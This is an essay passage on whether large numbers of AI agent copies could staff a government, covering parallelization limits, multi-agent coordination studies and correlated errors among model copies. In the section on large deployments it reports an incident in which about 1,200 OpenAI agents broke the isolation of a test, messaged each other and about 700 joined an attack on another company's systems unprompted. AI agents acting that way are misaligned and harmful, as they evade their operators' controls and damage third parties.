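Ordinary software already handles much of the record keeping. A database can lock an entry while one user edits it, and a tax rate stored in one place changes for everyone at once. Resolving conflicts and checking work take judgement, so they are more likely to limit an AI administration.

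### The scarcer of effort and coordination

The economist Phil Trammell argues that adding more AI workers can stop helping even when chips are plentiful. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, is concerned with research, and especially with AI systems that do AI research. Standard economic models assume that doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, however many there already are. Trammell thinks this is implausible. In his model, useful effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the raw effort or the means to divide it, coordinate it and put the results back together. He calls those means parallelization technology. In symbols:

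useful effort = min(R, P)

R is the effort available, and P is the most effort that current methods can use at once. The smaller of the two is the limit.

P is limited partly because some steps have to wait for others. In Trammell's example, a robot factory can't double its productivity in ten minutes by hiring more engineers, because the engineers have to find, install and test improvements, probably several times over. The other reason is that researchers have to avoid repeating each other's work, learn from each other's results and combine what they find.

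Better tools raise P, and Trammell gives Anthropic's development of agent teams as an example. He thinks P has usually grown fast enough that the real shortage was of researchers. Automation could change this by increasing R very quickly. But he says hardly anyone has studied how fast P can grow, so he identifies a possible limit without establishing where it is.

### How far the argument applies to government

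Trammell's argument is strongest for research, because repeating the same research is nearly worthless. But every tax return needs processing, because each belongs to a different taxpayer. With millions of returns waiting, a ruler could give a different one to each of the 480,000 agents that might do the reference country's desk work, and hardly any of them would need to talk to each other. The same is true of most permits, pension claims and licence renewals.

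Some files take time no matter how many agents are available. If a building permit requires a site visit and a month for neighbours to object, it will take at least a month even with a thousand extra instances.

Budgeting and emergency response are harder to divide. Each ministry's share of the budget depends on what the others get. In a flood, where to send an ambulance depends on which roads are open, which hospitals have beds and where the other ambulances have gone, all of which change by the hour. Disputes between offices can't be split, since the whole task is to weigh one office's needs against another's.

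The number of possible conversations also grows much faster than the number of agents. There are about 115 billion pairs among 480,000 agents. Governments avoid most of these conversations with a hierarchy. If each supervisor directs 20 others, the 480,000 agents need 24,000 supervisors, who need 1,200 above them, then 60, then 3, then 1. That adds about 25,000 agents, or 5 per cent, which a ruler with enough chips could easily run.

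A hierarchy loses information, though, because each level summarises what it hears from below. If every summary keeps 90 per cent of what matters (an invented figure), only 59 per cent is left after five levels. Human governments have the same problem. An AI at the top could read far more of the original files than a minister can, but not all of them.

### Experiments with small groups

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the most careful comparison of single agents with groups. It covers 260 combinations of AI model, task and form of organisation. In some groups, the agents worked separately and pooled their answers. In others, they took direction from an orchestrator (an agent that assigns and combines the work), debated as equals, or combined direction with debate. Each group had roughly the same total budget for reasoning as a single agent.

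The table gives average scores, with the best and worst of the four kinds of group for each task. Some of the worst scores are calculated from the percentage changes in the paper.

| Task | One agent | Best group | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | 63% | 55% |
| Common business tasks | 63% | 66% | 56% |
| Finding information on the web | 32% | 35% | 21% |
| Fixing software | 52% | 51% | 44% |
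| Technical tasks on a computer's command line | 34% | 35% | 28% |
| Planning in the game Minecraft | 57% | 35% | 17% |

Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents because one can read a company's official filings while another follows the news about regulators and a third looks at the company's operations. In the Minecraft tasks, each step depends on the one before, and the groups created unnecessary subtasks to share. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and made the wall. A group assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the supplies, which every agent could already see.

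A tax investigation into a large company probably resembles the financial tasks. Much other office work is closer to the business tasks, where the best groups gained only about 3 percentage points. This suggests that most office jobs would need one competent instance rather than a group.

A group under an orchestrator also needed nearly four times as many tokens as a single agent to reach the same performance. The total number of reasoning turns grew faster than the group, so doubling a fairly large group would more than triple the turns if the trend continued.

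Even so, the extra computing would be manageable for a ruler who used groups only where they helped. If a fifth of the reference country's desk work needed groups, and groups took four times as many agents to do the same work, the total would rise from 480,000 agents to about 770,000. That is still only about 2 per cent of the lowest estimate of what the world's chips could run by the end of 2027. One company's chips might not be enough, because other uses would compete for them.

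Kim, Gu and colleagues also report that agents working separately amplified errors 17-fold, compared with about fourfold under an orchestrator. These figures estimate how much extra work coordination failures caused. Groups failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents did.

These results tell us more about which tasks suit a group than about how big a group can get, and there are good reasons not to apply them directly to a government. The largest groups had only nine agents. The fixed budget also put groups at a disadvantage because each member had less computing, whereas a ruler with spare chips could give every member a full share. Finally, the researchers' statistical model for predicting performance explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in new cases.

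*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (2025) collected more than 1,600 annotated records from seven systems and noted that groups of agents often gained very little on popular tests. It traced failures to causes including poor instructions, agents working at cross purposes and weak checking.

Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined 3,211 failed runs in fields including medicine, finance and coding. Many failures appeared after the agents had seen each other's answers, when the group settled too early or overruled a member who was right. Mistakes in the first round were usually not the main problem. Because the study covers only failures, it doesn't measure how often a group helps. But it suggests that AI judges on an appeal panel should write down their views before they read each other's.

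### Experiments with larger groups

In *Silo-Bench*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested groups of up to 100 AI agents. They split the data for a problem equally among the agents, let them exchange messages or files, and asked each one to solve the whole problem. In the easiest tasks, one agent could collect a result from each of the others, much as a treasury adds up district revenues. At the next level, each agent mostly needed information from its neighbours. In the hardest tasks, any agent might need information from any other. The table shows the success rates for DeepSeek-V3.1, the best of the three models tested.

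| Kind of task | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting results in one place | 85% | 69% | 41% |
| Exchanging with neighbours | 62% | 28% | 14% |
| Everyone may need everyone | 36% | 10% | 0% |

Coordination caused only part of this decline, because the amount of data also grew with the group. Liu and colleagues checked this by giving all the data to a single agent running another model, GPT-OSS-120B. On the easiest tasks, its success rate fell from 97 per cent with two agents' worth of data to 20 per cent with a hundred agents' worth. The groups of 100 scored 10 per cent. Splitting the work therefore reduced the success rate by half for a hundred agents and by about 15 per cent for a pair.

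The agents' failures resembled those of a large office. One agent in a group of 100 answered after hearing from only 28 others, and gave 208 when the right answer was 114. In another run, the 100 agents submitted 12 different answers. On the hardest tasks, groups did worse when one agent emerged as leader, because the leader could not handle all the data it received.

A real administration would avoid some of these problems. Not every clerk would need to know the national total, and an ordinary computer program can add up district revenues without mistakes. Liu and colleagues did not test a formal hierarchy and left out the leading closed models because of their cost. Silo-Bench is more relevant to problems that a program can't solve, such as working out from a hundred district reports whether a famine is starting.

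Adding agents can also increase total output while making each agent less efficient. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026), doubling the number of OpenAI o3-mini agents from 10 to 20 raised the number of completed tasks from 103 to 187, but the study's measure of efficiency fell from 95 to 47 per cent. A ruler would probably accept this fairly small loss, since output still rose by 82 per cent. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that in software-building tests, each agent used the fewest tokens in groups of about eight, and coordination took up a growing share of the effort in larger groups.

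Results also depend on what the agents have to do together. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents* (2026) found that most models scored only about 6 per cent overall. They did better at handovers than at building something together. In a handover, one agent starts something and another finishes it soon after. Much office work consists of handovers, as when the registry records a death and the pensions office acts on it.

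Good design can keep the cost of coordination down. *MACRO-LLM* (2026) describes a simulated fleet in which each agent received a compressed summary of the others' behaviour instead of all their messages. The cost per agent stayed at about $17 to $18 a run as the fleet grew from 8 to 32 agents. One measure of error fell by about 40 per cent, but one measure of variability nearly doubled. The task was narrow, and a summary was enough for it. An agent that settles disputes between ministries may need the details that a summary leaves out.

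### Two large deployments

Companies already run far more agents than these experiments did. Anthropic reportedly has about 30,000 working at a time on an internal platform, one-sixteenth of the 480,000 in the reference country. But we can't tell from that number how many of them cooperate. If they work on separate pieces of software, they may need little coordination.

An incident in July 2026 provides more direct evidence of cooperation. About 1,200 OpenAI agents were in a test that should have kept them isolated from each other. METR investigated and reported that they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined an attack on another company's systems. OpenAI had not told them to do this.

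So hundreds of agents can coordinate on a shared aim even when nobody has designed a structure for them. We can't tell from the incident how efficiently they did it, or whether they could have run a ministry. But agents that can organise themselves may do so for purposes the ruler did not choose. Colonial governors worried about what chiefs and clerks arranged among themselves, and a ruler might have to read an enormous number of messages to find out what AI officials were arranging.

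### When the copies make the same mistake

Correlated error means that many instances make the same mistake because they share a model. This is why the second instance in the benefits-office example might miss many of the first one's mistakes.

Suppose a tax code has 200 rules, and each of 1,000 officials has a 5 per cent chance of misreading any given rule. Each official handles 200 files, one under each rule. In one country the officials make their mistakes independently. In another they are identical copies, so when one misreads a rule, they all do.

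| | 1,000 independent officials | 1,000 identical copies |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong files out of 200,000, on average | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Usual range | 9,800 to 10,200 | 4,000 to 16,000 |
| Wrong files under any one rule | About 50 out of 1,000 | None or all 1,000 |
| Chance that a second official would correct a wrong file | 95% | 0% |

The average number of mistakes is the same, but they are distributed differently. With independent officials, a widow who gets the wrong answer can appeal to another official and will probably win. With copies, every widow whose case falls under the misread rule gets the wrong answer, and appealing to another copy doesn't help. Once somebody notices the mistake, the copies are easier to correct, because one new instruction fixes all 1,000, while a ruler with independent officials has to find the 50 who misread each rule.

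Real cases fall between these extremes. Copies don't always give identical answers, and human officials who learned from the same manual share some mistakes. Statisticians describe the overlap with a correlation ρ, which is 0 for independent errors and 1 for identical ones. If a ruler averages the judgements of n officials, they are worth only this many independent ones:

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 officials and a correlation of only 0.1, the result is about 10, and raising the number of officials to a million would barely change it. Large numbers of AI instances therefore help a great deal when each works on a separate file, but very little when they give second opinions on the same one.

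*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often different models make the same mistake. Among 71 models answering 14,042 multiple-choice questions, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. In another set of 349 models, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent at random. These percentages are not values of ρ, so they can't go straight into the formula.

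The overlap was larger for models from the same company and for more accurate models. Part of it may come from errors in the answer keys, which can cause two good models to both be marked wrong for the right answer. Even so, like Toloka's tests, the results suggest that buying a second model would not give a ruler independent checks. Copies of one model presumably overlap even more, though this study did not compare them.

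Kim, Garg and colleagues also simulated hiring, which is a little like applying for a permit at several offices. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would have got no interviews. When each firm used a language model picked at random from a varied set, about 20 per cent got none. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, since good judges should reject the same weak candidates. But anyone the models wrongly marked down would have had little chance of doing better elsewhere.

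The problem also appears in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 per cent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent, so most of the vote's failures were on questions that some model had answered correctly. Weak models on the panel explain part of this, and a ruler could leave them out. But *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found 160 questions, out of more than 12,000, that all 37 of the models it studied got wrong, so no panel drawn from those models could have corrected the errors.

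### Whether copies would coordinate better than people

Trammell thinks automated researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. Without years of training, new instances can start with the same model and information and share records. He expects this to produce a large one-time increase in the number of workers a project can use. He also points out that AI models presumably won't leave to start a rival company.

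These advantages seem at least as large in government. A colonial cadet had to learn the language and the law before he could run a district, and when he went home on leave, he took much of his knowledge of the district with him. An AI instance could give its successor a complete file. If the ruler changed a pension rule, every AI pensions clerk could apply it a minute later. Copies would also tend to treat similar cases the same way, which is difficult for large human bureaucracies.

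But instances that share a model don't automatically share everything they learn on the job. If an instance in the north discovers that a landowner is bribing surveyors, the instances in the south will know only if it writes this down and they read it. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) lists each agent's limited view among the reasons groups can fail in ways their members would not. A shared model didn't guarantee agreement in Silo-Bench either. All the agents in each group ran the same model, including the 100 that gave 12 different answers.

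Updates are another difficulty. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* warns that a new version of a model can change how a whole group behaves, so any updated agent needs retesting. A human civil service replaces a few per cent of its staff each year, whereas a ruler who upgraded every AI official overnight would replace the entire service at once. Upgrading one office at a time would be safer, but the offices might apply the same law differently for a while.

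Trammell considers the similarity in how copies think a severe limitation for now, but he expects that developers will eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones, because models are easier to alter than brains. Mixing existing models is not an easy substitute. In a small set of tests by Kim, Gu and colleagues, mixed groups under an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than groups made up only of the stronger model, while mixed groups that debated as equals scored 2 points higher.

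The ruler could also have people look for mistakes that the copies share, and this would take few people. In the tax example, they could check 20 files under each of the 200 rules, or 4,000 in all. At an hour a file, that is about a year's work for two people. Because the copies get every file under a misread rule wrong, the first file checked under that rule would reveal the mistake.

Real mistakes are harder to catch because nobody has a complete list of the ways to misread a law, and some errors appear only in unusual cases. A whole government would need many more than two checkers, though still far fewer than the clerks they replaced. The checkers would have to know the country well enough to recognise a wrong answer, so most would probably be native officials, and some would have land or relatives affected by the decisions they checked.
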